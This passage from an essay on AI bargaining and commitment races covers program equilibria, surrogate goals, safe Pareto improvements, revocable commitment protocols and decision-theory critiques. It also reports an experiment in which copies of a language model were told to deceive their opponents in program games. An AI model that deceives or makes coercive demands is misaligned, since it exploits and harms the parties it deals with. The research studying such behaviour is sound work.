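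In one of his examples, Alice and Bob are in separate rooms, each with two buttons, and an experimenter tells each of them which button to press. Both win $500 if both obey, both win $100 if only one does, and they win nothing if neither does. The best plan for the pair is to obey, and Alice can follow it without assuming that Bob's mind works like hers, as long as she expects him to be rational and to have no reason to cheat her. Slepnev had been telling people for years that updateless theory couldn't be used in real life, because the original version required proofs about the inner workings of other people's minds, but this version doesn't require them.

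The idea depends somewhat more on the other players than it seems to. A commenter pointed out that if everyone else has settled on a worse plan, following the best one alone may be a mistake. Slepnev accepted this and said that his opinion of the idea kept changing.

He also suggested an extension to players with different aims, provided that some group of them can jointly secure the best possible result for each member. This still doesn't cover the prisoner's dilemma or Chicken. In Chicken, the best outcome for one driver is the second worst for the other. If the drivers cared only about the sum of their payoffs, a crash would be worth −20 and every other outcome 0, so each could swerve without wondering what the other would do. Slepnev thinks decision theory reaches its limit once the drivers want different things. He compares trying to reduce game theory to decision theory to going back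 from Einstein to Newton, and doubts that anyone will ever succeed.

When colleagues were excited about formal models of programs that cooperate after examining each other's code, Slepnev predicted that the work would lead to a "zoo of solutions" with no single best one, and he believes it did. His commenter also considered a zoo quite likely, though he had recently become more hopeful. Having many solutions is worse for two bargainers than for a single agent. A single agent could use any good solution, but two bargainers may pick different ones, and each solution works only if both sides pick it.

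Wei Dai was also unsure that a general solution exists. He had been thinking about commitment races since 2009 without much progress, and believed everyone else was stuck in about the same place. He accepted that Yudkowsky could say what he would do in a particular game, but Dai did not know how to turn such answers into a decision theory, even an informal one. He found it plausible that everyone can do no better than race as cleverly as they can, or mix racing with trade and cooperation. He thought this was a problem for decision theory itself, so nobody should assume that the right answer is roughly known and only has to be built into machines.

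### Whether sensible agents would race

Yudkowsky thinks that races to commit first happen only between agents who behave foolishly when they meet someone who seems committed. Under his probabilistic rule, a bargainer who demands $6 of the $10 gains nothing by it, even if she committed before he had thought about the game, so there is no reason to race. He is particularly suspicious of any theory in which the agent that can think less gets $9. He admits that he cannot derive the right structure from first principles, but he expects that whatever explains the $6 case will also explain the others.

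Kokotajlo largely agreed, since an agent who follows Yudkowsky's rule isn't a coward and so isn't the kind of agent he had in mind. He worried that people might build AI systems that simply choose the best response to whatever they face, because the standard theories recommend this. He also noted that bullying becomes less attractive as more potential victims are known to resist, because it then leads mostly to damaging fights. This answers part of the problem, but it depends on whom the would-be bully expects to meet.

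In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), the researcher Anthony DiGiovanni examines the rule "demand a fair share and resist unfair demands in proportion". He argues that it solves the problem only on the assumption that either virtually everyone capable of high-stakes bargaining will adopt the same rule, or the opponent will choose her policy as a best response to one's own. He asks why anyone should be confident of the second. The fair bargainer refuses to let his policy depend on hers because he doesn't want her to exploit him, and she may refuse to let hers depend on his for the same reason.

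Suppose a proposer expects nine in ten responders to accept anything and the tenth to follow Yudkowsky's rule. If she always demands $9, she gets about $8.60 on average. Demanding $9 from the tenth responder earns her slightly less than an even split would, but she may prefer not to find out whom she is facing, because if she is known to adjust her demands, every responder has a reason to be firm. When she meets the tenth responder, the deal fails 45% of the time. This is bad luck for her, but her policy was good given her prior. By following Yudkowsky's rule, the responder avoids rewarding her demand, though he still doesn't get his $5.

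DiGiovanni grants that updatelessness, if an agent can achieve it and prove it to others, prevents one kind of bad commitment. An agent who committed to a rule only because she overlooked a better one can instead do what a wiser version of her past self would have wanted. But that wiser self would still want to avoid being swayed by the other side's demand. If both sides ignore each other's demands, they are back to choosing simultaneously in Chicken, and with the payoffs above, each should drive straight if her prior gives the other at least a 90% chance of swerving. The two sides may not have the same prior.

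Sharing a decision theory isn't enough to fix this. Two agents may both aim to be updateless and still describe the dispute differently, notice different evidence about each other, or take different shortcuts in their reasoning. DiGiovanni also doubts that experience would make them converge on the same bargaining method. A method works only against particular opponents, and two capable agents may have learned from quite different opponents.

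He expects intelligent agents to usually avoid catastrophic conflict, and fair demands to be more common than aggressive ones because more opponents will accept them. But he claims that an agent with unusual aims, or unusual confidence that others will back down, could reasonably risk making an aggressive demand. This seems a fair reply to Yudkowsky, whose rule shows how a sensible agent can respond to a demand but not that only a foolish agent would make it.

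DiGiovanni tests the same argument on Yudkowsky's 2013 principle, which lets two sides who disagree about fairness avoid a fight by settling on a deal that is worse for both. An AI system that expected its opponent to back down anyway, and didn't much mind fighting, might decline such a compromise. If it accepted, the opponent would no longer fear a fight and might open with a higher demand. The opponent could promise not to, but to check that promise, the first system would have to know what the opponent would have demanded if the first system had declined.

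## The view that commitments should be conditional and open to checking

A promise like that would be easier to check if each side could read the procedure by which the other decides, because it could then also see what the other would have done in cases that never arose. Some researchers want to build commitments this way, with each side adopting a procedure that responds to the other's and both procedures open to inspection. Such a procedure is still a policy, but its input is the other side's policy. This would remove the vagueness of Schmied's great commitment, where what "would have been good" for one side depended on what the other was committed to. A written procedure can specify what its owner will do for every procedure it might meet, so any two procedures produce a definite outcome.

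### Programs that read each other

Theorists study this idea with program games, in which each player submits a program instead of choosing an act. Each program receives the other's code as input, and its output is the player's act. The economist Preston McAfee described an early example in 1984. His program plays the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defecting. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call it CliqueBot, because it cooperates only with its own clique. Here is how it does against two simpler programs, with the row player's payoff first:

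| | Always cooperate | Always defect | CliqueBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| Always defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| CliqueBot | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Two programs that always defect are in equilibrium, as in the ordinary game, but so are two CliqueBots. A player who replaces her CliqueBot with a program that defects gets 1 instead of 2, because the other CliqueBot also defects. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term program equilibrium for a set of programs in which no player can gain by changing only her own. Schelling could have accepted submitting a program as a real commitment, because a player who has done so cannot reconsider later.

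CliqueBot compares text, so it defects against a program that does the same thing but is written slightly differently. Barasz and colleagues expect a population of such programs to end up in something like a war between incompatible cliques, much like Kokotajlo's two AI systems with different formulas for fairness. A more tolerant program would have to predict what the other program will do. It could do this by running the other program, but if the other program does the same, each runs a copy of the other running a copy of itself, and neither finishes.

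Their alternative, FairBot, searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates, and B the statement that the second does.

1. The first program's code shows that if there is a proof of B, then A is true. The second program's code shows that if there is a proof of A, then B is true.
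2. A proof of "A and B" would contain a proof of each. So if there is a proof that both cooperate, both do cooperate. Anyone who has the two programs can prove this conditional statement.
3. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, concerns any statement P. If a formal system can prove "if this system contains a proof of P, then P is true", it can also prove P itself.
4. Let P be "both cooperate". Step 2 supplies what the theorem requires, so there is a proof that both cooperate. Each program finds it, and both cooperate.

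Vladimir Slepnev, who predicted the "zoo of solutions", was the first to prove this. The programs cooperate, although mutual defection may seem equally consistent, because they look for proofs of cooperation and not of defection. FairBots can also cooperate when they are written in different programming languages. Against a program that always defects, FairBot finds no proof of cooperation and defects, so nobody can exploit it as long as its logic proves only true statements.

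FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which earns it 2 when it could have earned 3 by defecting. A variant called PrudentBot avoids this by also requiring, before it cooperates, a proof that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against programs that always cooperate.

Two FairBots avoid the paradox of Gibbard's jumping robots because the same outcome satisfies both. So reading each other's code helps most when the two sides' aims are compatible.

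Proofs are also hard to find outside simple cases. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about the output of a large neural network. They instead study programs that simulate their opponents, using randomness to keep two such programs from simulating each other forever. The simplest such program cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise runs the other program and copies what it does. When two of these meet, the chain of simulations stops after 20 programs on average. The last one cooperates, and all the others copy it. However, a program that always defects can exploit this one 5% of the time.

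### The choice among equilibria

None of this determines which outcome the players reach. Tennenholtz proved that a program equilibrium can produce almost any outcome in which each player gets at least as much as she could secure if the other player were trying to minimize her payoff. For any such outcome, each player can submit a program that plays its part in the outcome if the other program is the expected one, and otherwise minimizes the other player's payoff. Neither player can then gain by submitting a different program.

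In the version of Chicken where a crash gives each driver −10, a driver facing someone determined to drive straight can swerve and get −1. Every outcome except the crash gives both drivers at least −1, so all three can be program equilibria. Of these, only "both swerve" is not already an equilibrium in ordinary Chicken, because each driver would rather drive straight if the other is going to swerve. But if both submit the program "swerve if the other program is identical, otherwise drive straight", a driver who switches to another program can get −1 at best, so both keep it. Programs therefore make this peaceful outcome stable, but they don't rule out the other two. The same construction can make any division of $100 an equilibrium, including one that gives a player $99.

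Two players can therefore submit programs that belong to different equilibria. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives an example in which a woman and a man let AI assistants arrange a meeting. There are three possible times, and they meet only if both assistants choose the same one. The first time is worth 3 to her and 1 to him, the second is worth 1 to her and 3 to him, and the third is worth 1 to each. Suppose each person expects the other to submit a program that holds out for its owner's favourite time but gives way to any program that always insists. Each person's best response is then to submit a program that always insists. If both do, they don't meet and both get nothing, just as two drivers crash when each thinks the other probably hasn't committed.

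### Moving the threat to something harmless

Parties that can't be sure of agreeing might still make disagreement less damaging. In 2022 Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed looking for safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how parties bargain that leave none of them worse off, whatever their original strategies were. For example, two countries that would otherwise fight over a territory could hold a lottery instead, with each country's chance of winning the same as it would have been in the war. They could do this without agreeing on a fair division.

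A surrogate goal does something similar for threats. The agent gives its representative a new goal that the agent itself doesn't care about, so that opponents will threaten that instead. In the earlier extortion example, a criminal demands $1,000 from a company and can spend $100 to destroy data worth $3,000 to it. The company gives in to such threats 30% of the time. Suppose it now delegates its negotiations to a program whose goals also include preserving a decoy, a file of no use to anyone. The program gives in to threats against the decoy 30% of the time, just as it does to threats against the data. Destroying the decoy would cost the criminal only $95.

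| | Threat against the data | Threat against the decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal's cost of carrying it out | $100 | $95 |
| Company's loss if he does | $3,000 | $0 |
| Criminal's average gain | $230.00 | $233.50 |
| Company's average loss | $2,400 | $300 |

The criminal does slightly better by threatening the decoy, so he threatens that. The company pays him just as often, but when it refuses, it loses only a useless file. If the company gives in with some other probability p, the criminal still gains (1 − p) × $5 from the change and the company gains (1 − p) × $3,000. The improvement is safe because neither can lose from it, however often the company gives in. But the extortion continues, and the company still pays $300 on average.

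The arrangement depends on the criminal believing that the program treats the decoy like the data. The company will be tempted to make the program always refuse, because refusing no longer harms the company and would save it the $300. If the criminal foresees that, he will go back to threatening the data. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, discusses two ways of stating what the company has to promise. It could promise to be exactly as firm as if the criminal had not gone along with the arrangement, or as firm as if it had known in advance that he would not. These differ for a bargainer who demands 60% of the total whatever the other side does, but who would have demanded only 50% had she known that the other side would refuse to take part. She keeps the first promise but breaks the second.

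DiGiovanni leaves open which promise an opponent should insist on. He also suggests that a surrogate goal may work only if the agent adopts it before making any other bargaining commitment, since otherwise someone with nothing at stake could have set the demands. An agent with a surrogate goal therefore still has to stick to a policy. For example, the company must keep giving in 30% of the time to threats that no longer hurt it.

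### What each side can secure

Even when both sides want an improvement, they may disagree about which one. Two countries disputing a territory might both prefer a lottery to war, whether it gives the first country a 60% chance of winning the territory or a 40% chance. If each country insists on the lottery it prefers, they are bargaining again. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that players can still secure a minimum payoff without agreeing on anything in advance.

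Their programs renegotiate, each starting from a default, which is whatever its owner would have submitted anyway. If two such programs have defaults that would clash, each specifies a set of outcomes that its owner would accept and that would be better for both players than the clash. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule selects an outcome from the overlap. Otherwise, the programs follow their defaults. Because each program specifies a set, the players don't have to choose the same single outcome.

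The minimum is the player's worst payoff in any efficient outcome, meaning one where nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. In the scheduling example, it is 1 for each person. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, a less technical account of the result, uses the example of a territory worth 100 that two nations can divide in any way. If they fail to agree, they fight a war that gives each an average payoff of −50. The worst efficient outcome for either nation is to concede the whole territory and get 0, so the result guarantees each nation at least 0.

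Suppose one nation has decided what to demand and is considering whether to add a clause to its program. Under the clause, if the demands clash and the other program has a similar clause, both nations will accept some outcome worth 0 to each, such as leaving the territory empty.

- If the demands are compatible, the clause has no effect.
- If they clash and the other side has no such clause, there is a war, as there would have been anyway.
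- If they clash and both sides have the clause, each gets 0 instead of −50.

The clause can therefore only help, unless the other nation responds by demanding more, which it might do because a clash would now harm it less. The fallback must therefore give that nation no more than it would have got by conceding everything. If the fallback were worth 30 to it, it would have a good reason to refuse any offer below 30. Yudkowsky's 2013 principle, that one should accept less only if the other side also gets less than its fair deal, guards against the same danger. DiGiovanni and colleagues also argue that each player would choose such a program for her own sake.

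That argument depends on strong assumptions. Players must know each other's payoffs, commit at the same time, and be able to read each other's programs exactly. Each must also be certain that nobody will bargain harder against her because she is willing to renegotiate. If two programs would do equally well, players must choose the one that leaves more room for agreement. However, they need not agree about fairness or hold correct beliefs about what others will submit.

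The assumption about bargaining harder is the weakest. Its defence is that a player could withdraw the fallback from anyone who bargains harder. But DiGiovanni has since acknowledged that the program in the proof needs reworking, because it offers its fallback unconditionally and so invites exploitation. He also mentions the objection that opponents may not look closely at a program, and might simply demand more from anyone known to renegotiate.

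The guarantee matters most when conflict would be worse than total surrender. If two nuclear powers would each rather concede everything than be annihilated, neither will be annihilated, provided the assumptions hold. The guarantee matters little in a wage dispute, because a union gains hardly anything from a promise that it will do no worse than if it had accepted the employer's first offer. Players can't always secure more than this minimum, because a player who is nearly certain that the other side will accept her favourite outcome as the fallback has no reason to offer anything more generous.

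### Promises that others can check afterwards

Governments and most other negotiators can't read each other's code. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, ask what parties can achieve with promises that everyone can check by observing what happened. Courts can enforce such promises, and parties may also keep them to protect their reputations.

The simplest kind is a promise not to do something. Suppose Alice, a lawyer, is negotiating a contract with Bob and can hide loopholes in the fine print. Bob therefore insists on a very simple contract, which is worth less to both of them than a more flexible one. If Alice credibly promises not to use loopholes, Bob can accept the flexible contract. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's figures, this raises each party's payoff by exactly 1 for every combination of demands they might make, including those that lead to no favourable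 agreement.

Another of their examples concerns two countries that dispute part of a seaway, which melting ice has opened to ships. Each can claim that part by sending its navy or by making an announcement. If only one sends its navy, that country wins the claim. If both make announcements, they share control, and if both send navies, they go to war. The countries could instead agree to write "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper, turn the papers over together, and settle the dispute by a random draw whose odds depend on what they wrote.

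| What they write | Average payoffs if they acted on it | Average payoffs from the draw |
|---|---|---|
| Both "announcement" | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| One "navy", the other "announcement" | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Both "navy" | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Each payoff in the last column is 0.6 times the original payoff, plus 2. Each country therefore ranks its options as it did before, and Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that it will write down the option it would have chosen originally. Neither country ends up worse off, whichever options they would have chosen.

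The draw can give higher payoffs because it includes outcomes that the countries would normally avoid. If only one country claimed the entire seaway, including the other's territory, international outrage would give the other country the advantage. If both claim all of it and only one sends its navy, they get 8 and −1, a higher total than from any outcome in the original dispute. A country that writes "navy" against "announcement" has a two-thirds chance of the 8 and a one-third chance of the −1, for an average of 5. If both write "navy", the draw gives them an even chance of shared control or a real war over the disputed part. They must actually fight if the draw selects war, and that is likely to be the hardest promise to keep. A government might also write "navy" more readily than it would send one.

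Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that no draw of this kind can help two players if the original dispute has two or more different outcomes that no available alternative could improve on for both. The draw has to scale or shift each player's payoffs by a fixed rule, such as multiplying by 0.6 and adding 2. An outcome that can't be improved must keep the same payoffs, and a rule of this kind that leaves two different payoffs unchanged leaves all of them unchanged. The draw therefore can't help in the version of Chicken where each driver loses 10 in a crash, because when the drivers don't crash, one can gain only by taking something from the other. The method requires an unused source of gain, like the one in the seaway example.

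### Bargaining before and after the programs are known

Program games usually assume that both sides submit finished programs at the same time. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, June 2026) proposes a looser model, because AI systems might gradually acquire the ability to commit and learn about each other along the way. The model divides a dispute into two phases, with the second beginning once each side knows which single program the other has committed to.

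In the bargaining phase that follows, the programs exchange demands and declare what they will do if the talks fail, such as walking away or fighting. If the demands are compatible, they divide the resource accordingly. If both sides lock in incompatible demands, each does what it declared. For example, a program could demand everything from an opponent it can prove would give in, and otherwise accept no less than half.

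Most of the important decisions come in the phase before this, when each side has three kinds of action open to it:

- It can commit, either to a single program or to some limit on the program it will later choose. It might delegate the choice to a successor, or bind itself to follow a particular decision theory.
- It can open or close a channel through which it would learn of the other side's commitments.
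- It can prepare, by thinking longer or by developing better ways to make commitments and prove them.

Closing a channel resembles the blindfold in the Copenhagen experiment. Suppose Alice wants to adopt a sophisticated program but can't yet prove that she has. Bob might commit to a high demand in the meantime, but only if he expects her to learn of it and give way. By closing her channel, Alice shows him that his commitment would not influence her. The risk is that Bob may close his channel too.

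DiGiovanni does not assume that the two sides reach any kind of equilibrium, have accurate early beliefs about each other, or share a decision theory. An equilibrium requires each side's program to be the best response to the one the other actually submitted, but until the sides can read each other's programs, they have to guess. Without these assumptions, the model is more realistic than most program games, but it doesn't predict what the parties will do. The model also leaves out private information, doubtful commitments and dealings with third parties, so neither side has a reputation to protect.

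Being able to inspect commitments doesn't by itself prevent commitment races, because two AI systems might still commit before either can check on the other. Each could revoke its demand if it clashes with the other's, but DiGiovanni argues that a system known to revoke its demands invites the other to make high ones, so each may prefer a demand it can't revoke.

One proposed protocol tries to solve this by making every commitment revocable for a fixed time, and by giving the two sides different rights. The parties register their commitments with a body that everyone trusts to record the time, such as a blockchain network or an international authority. The main rules are:

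1. A commitment becomes binding only after a delay, say one minute. Until then, whoever made it can revoke it.
2. Before the minute is up, each party submits a sealed decision to keep or revoke its commitment, and reveals it afterwards. Anyone who learns the decision early may cancel the commitment, so there is little point in leaking it to frighten the other side.
3. A party can make its decision depend on another party's only if the other party's deadline comes first.

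Suppose one driver in Chicken registers a commitment to drive straight, and a second later the other does the same without having seen hers. In an ordinary commitment race, they would crash. Under these rules, only he can submit the decision "revoke mine if she keeps hers". She keeps hers, so he swerves, and she gets 1 and he gets −1 instead of −10 each. The delay also gives them time to notice less obvious conflicts between their commitments. A further rule lets them exchange conditional offers, so she might give up her advantage in return for a payment.

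The protocol's main weakness is that it works only for commitments made through it. A driver who can bind herself immediately by some other means regains the advantage that the delay was supposed to remove. The trusted body would have to be easier to use or more credible than every alternative, and parties that already have a better way to commit would have little reason to join. Even among those who do join, the driver who registered later can still refuse to revoke, hoping that the other will back down. Registering first also remains an advantage, so the drivers still race to register.

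### Language models as players

Language models, which generate text and code, have made it possible to run program games as experiments. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether the models understand the programs they would play against. They gave twelve models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

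The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time. It did about as well when the researchers hid the names of the strategies, and was still right 84.2% of the time when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. This suggests that it followed the logic of the programs rather than just recognising famous strategies. Weaker models improved greatly when told to reason step by step, one of them from 40.2% to 79.7%. These models are all more than a year old, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes. But an error rate of one in eight would be serious for someone deciding whether an opponent's program will carry out a threat. The test also covered only behaviour towards a single, very simple opponent.

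Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. They ran each pairing ten times, with ten stages per run. In each stage, each copy wrote a program that played ten rounds. Before writing the next one, it could read its opponent's last program and see the results. They told some copies only to maximise their own score, others to also avoid deception and exploitation, and a third group to deceive where it would help. The programs played the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players collect coloured coins on a grid and each loses points when the other takes a coin of her colour.

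Players of every type generally scored best against the cooperative ones, but exploited them only moderately. The deceptive players did not score much better than their opponents. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. The model still adapted to its opponent between stages, but mostly by rewriting its program based on what had happened. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler over time and settled on variants of tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

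The researchers also used the average scores to simulate a population in which more successful types become more common. In the Coin Game, players who only maximised their own score took over completely. In the prisoner's dilemma, an entirely cooperative population and an entirely deceptive one were both stable, so the outcome depended on the starting mix. This fits Tennenholtz's result that programs that can read each other may reach different equilibria.

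These experiments are good evidence that language models can write programs that respond to an opponent's code, but weaker evidence that reading the code produced the cooperation. Tit for tat needs only the record of past moves, and people cooperate in repeated games without reading any code. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also had language models revise programs in response to their opponents' code, and they report good results in several coordination games and a cooperative foraging task. In most of these games, though, the main difficulty is reaching an outcome that suits both players, whereas negotiation is hard because the parties want different outcomes.

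An open-ended negotiation would also lack the fixed list of moves, known payoffs and full access to the other side's program that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner provided. Each program in their experiment committed the model for only ten rounds, after which the model could write a different one. Although an opponent could read each program in full, it could not inspect the model that would write the next one.

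## Does the other side respond to one's policy?

Refusing a ransom or retaliating against an attack harms the agent that does it, so a policy of doing so is worth having only if it changes what other people do. Programs that read each other's code can respond directly to each other's policies, but most bargainers have only an impression of each other.

### How well attackers must read their victims

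In the ransomware case, suppose that the ransom is $1,000 and that a company that refuses to pay loses $10,000. Attackers look at every company, strike only those they take for payers, and judge each company correctly with probability q. The average losses are:

- for a company that would pay: q × $1,000
- for a company that would refuse: (1 − q) × $10,000

Refusing is the better policy when q is above 10/11, or about 91%.

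Some attackers may not forecast whether a company will pay, and might just send the same infected email to every address they can find. Let s be the share of attackers who strike regardless, and suppose the others forecast with 99% accuracy. A company that pays then loses $990 + $10 × s on average, and one that refuses loses $100 + $9,900 × s. Paying becomes the better policy once s exceeds 890/9,890, or about 9%.

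| Accuracy of attackers who forecast | Payer's average loss if all attackers forecast | Refuser's average loss if all attackers forecast | Share striking regardless at which refusing stops being better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $900 | $1,000 | Refusing is never better |
| 95% | $950 | $500 | 4.8% |
| 99% | $990 | $100 | 9.0% |
| 100% | $1,000 | $0 | 10.0% |

Even perfect forecasts can't raise the limit above 10%, which is the ransom divided by the loss. If the attackers who forecast already do it well, a company should therefore worry more about how many attackers don't forecast at all.

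Suppose that 5% of attackers strike regardless. Refusing is still the better policy, with an average loss of $595 against about $990 for paying. But about 84% of the attacks on companies that refuse now come from attackers who would have struck anyway. A company with a policy of refusing that finds a ransom note should usually conclude that its policy could not have influenced this attacker, although the policy still requires it to refuse.

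Attackers may also choose not to predict whether a company will pay. If enough of them attacked regardless, sensible companies would start paying, which would benefit every attacker. But attacking a company that refuses is wasted work, so each attacker would rather leave it to the others. A single powerful opponent who deals with the same victims repeatedly wouldn't have this problem.

### Whether a decision can settle a forecast

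These calculations compare two groups of companies. They don't show that a company would be attacked less if it decided today to refuse. Suppose that nearly all hospitals pay, nearly all law firms refuse, and attackers look only at a company's industry. The attackers' forecasts could be 99% accurate, but a hospital that resolved to refuse would still be attacked as often as any other hospital, and would lose $10,000 each time instead of $1,000.

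Functional decision theory is supposed to distinguish the two cases. On this theory, the attacker's forecast varies with the company's decision if both are outputs of the same function, and the company's industry is not such an output. Critics object that "the same function" has no definite meaning here. MacAskill imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one would not. Whether the two run the same algorithm seems to depend on what the foreign minus sign means, and he thinks there may be no fact about that.

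The critics also object that supposing one's algorithm had given a different answer means supposing a mathematical falsehood, which Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledged as a gap in their theory. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, defends the theory by pointing out that any agent with a fixed decision procedure has to consider options it will not take, so every decision theory needs some way of reasoning about them. That is true, but causal decision theorists have an easier task because they can imagine a different act and its effects without changing any mathematical facts.

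The functional decision theorist also has to say what else would be different if a decision procedure had given another answer, even though that is impossible. An analyst in the criminal group might have a rough idea of how the company's board thinks. The critics say that nothing could settle whether the analyst's rough model would also have given another answer if the board's procedure had. Measuring how often the model and the board agree would not solve the problem, because industry and decision also agree 99% of the time. By that measure, the hospital would again conclude that refusing protects it.

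Armstrong's reply is to stop asking whether two algorithms are the same. An agent should count only those correspondences between its own decision process and the world that it can build, test and exploit. It decides in four steps:

1. It works out what causal decision theory recommends and what that is worth. This is its default.
2. It looks for processes in the world that probably match its own decision process, once inputs and outputs have been suitably relabelled.
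3. For each match, it finds the rule of conduct that would bring the most if the process followed the same rule, allowing for the chance that the match isn't real.
4. It adopts the best such rule if that beats the default, and otherwise does what causal decision theory recommends.

The two calculators match because anyone can translate between them by adding or removing a minus sign. A match can also be partial. Two negotiators from the same culture may match only in how they respond to a lowball offer, which is enough if they are facing one. An agent can test for a match in ordinary ways, such as trying many inputs to look for one where the two processes diverge, or running randomised trials to find out whether a predictor is responding to people's decisions or to some trait correlated with them. The hospital's supposed match fails because it would still be a hospital if it changed its decision.

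In the ransom case, step 3 repeats the earlier calculation. If the company thinks attackers either track its decision with 99% accuracy or will strike regardless, it needs to be about 91% confident that they track its decision before adopting a policy of refusing to pay.

This seems a good answer for someone in an actual dispute, because it turns an obscure question about algorithms into one that evidence can help answer. It is less satisfying as a defence of functional decision theory, because Armstrong expects that agents will often find no usable match and then behave like causal decision theorists, and that agents who are better at finding matches will legitimately decide differently. He also mostly avoids the question about impossible suppositions. His agent still imagines that another process would follow whatever rule it adopted, and he admits that a predictor who rewarded it for choosing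 its second-best rule would defeat it.

### From crude predictors to perfect ones

MacAskill also worried that if a crude predictor is made gradually more sophisticated, functional decision theory must at some point switch from recommending both boxes to recommending one. He thought it strange that so much should depend on a tiny change. Armstrong accepts the switch and adds that there can be several, because the recommendation depends on whether the agent has a match to exploit.

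His crudest predictor bases her predictions on nationality. Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, so she fills box B for every Scot. Since nobody's decision affects their nationality, everyone should take both boxes, and a Scot who takes only box B gives up $1,000 for nothing.

The next predictor is a perceptive person with good instincts about people. The agent would like to convey "I'll take one box if you're sharp enough to see that I will, and otherwise I'll take both", but that is hard to do, except perhaps between people who know each other well. Armstrong thinks the agent will usually take both boxes and the predictor will usually foresee it. If the predictor instead simulates the agent's whole decision process, the simulated choice obviously matches the real one, and the agent should take one box. But an agent who can tell whether she is in the simulation does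 even better, because she can take one box when simulated and both when the choice is real, and leave with $1,001,000.

The last case has a counterpart in extortion. A company that could tell an attacker's probe from a real attack would do best to refuse the probe and pay after the attack. Attackers who suspected this would learn little from probing, and companies that would refuse even after a real attack would find it harder to show that.

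Most human opponents resemble the perceptive person, and the advice is least certain for them. People with good instincts easily predict better than chance, and that accuracy would justify taking one box if it came from tracking the agent's decision itself. If it comes from traits that the agent can't change by deciding, she is in the same position as the Scot.

### What the agent already knows about itself

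Soares argues that Newcomb's problem is common in daily life because people constantly leak information about how they make decisions. For example, an untrustworthy person's face gives her away, so others decline to deal with her. DiGiovanni disputes this in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, arguing that what people already know about their own motives usually removes the apparent link between their choices and other people's predictions of them.

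Suppose half of all people are trustworthy. They keep 90% of their promises, and others trust them 90% of the time. For the other half, both figures are 10%. Within each half, whether someone is trusted on a given occasion has nothing to do with whether she then keeps her promise.

| | Others trusted those who kept their promise | Others trusted those who broke it |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 82% | 18% |
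| Trustworthy people | 90% | 90% |
| Untrustworthy people | 10% | 10% |

In the whole population, keeping a promise is strong evidence that others trusted you. But someone who knows she is trustworthy should look at the second row, where keeping the promise makes no difference to the chance that she was trusted. Her knowledge of her character "screens off" her choice from the forecast. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, after the urge, or tickle, that a smoker can notice before deciding whether to smoke.

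DiGiovanni adds that seriously considering a betrayal probably produces the telltale expression, so someone who considers it and then decides against it has already given herself away. He treats Soares's other examples similarly. Poker players control their faces to send signals that benefit them, which is ordinary cause and effect. A job candidate who resolves beforehand to be bold will seem confident and make a better impression, but one who arrives shy can't undo the first impression by choosing a bold answer later. The resolution leaves the candidate fewer options in the interview, so a causal decision theorist can benefit from it too. These are cases for binding oneself early, as Schelling recommended.

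The argument depends on how well people know themselves. Someone who isn't sure whether she is trustworthy learns something when she breaks a promise. And if a predictor reproduces the agent's reasoning down to its last step, nothing the agent knows beforehand can substitute for the decision. The argument also leaves XOR blackmail unresolved, since the evidential decision theorist pays even with perfect self-knowledge. DiGiovanni is sympathetic to taking one box in Newcomb's problem, but he claims that in real situations, links of this kind are usually absent or too weak to affect what one should do.

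An agent can also be too reluctant to see a link between her choice and a prediction of it. Armstrong imagines a predictor who makes one forecast before the agent chooses and runs an identical forecast afterwards. A causal decision theorist expects the two forecasts to agree, but she treats both as independent of her choice, even if they have matched it every time. In 2021, Oesterheld and Conitzer constructed a case in which such an agent voluntarily takes a bet that loses money on average.

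### How well people read each other

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier worked out how reliably people would have to recognise each other's character for being cooperative to benefit them. He divided people into conditional cooperators, who cooperate with anyone they take to be like themselves, and defectors, who always defect. He assumed that people are "translucent", meaning that others can recognise their character more often than by chance but not always.

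His result is easy to derive for a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Let r be the share of conditional cooperators in the population, p the probability that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and e the probability that a defector exploits one of them.

- A conditional cooperator averages 1 + r × p − (1 − r) × e.
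- A defector averages 1 + 2 × r × e.

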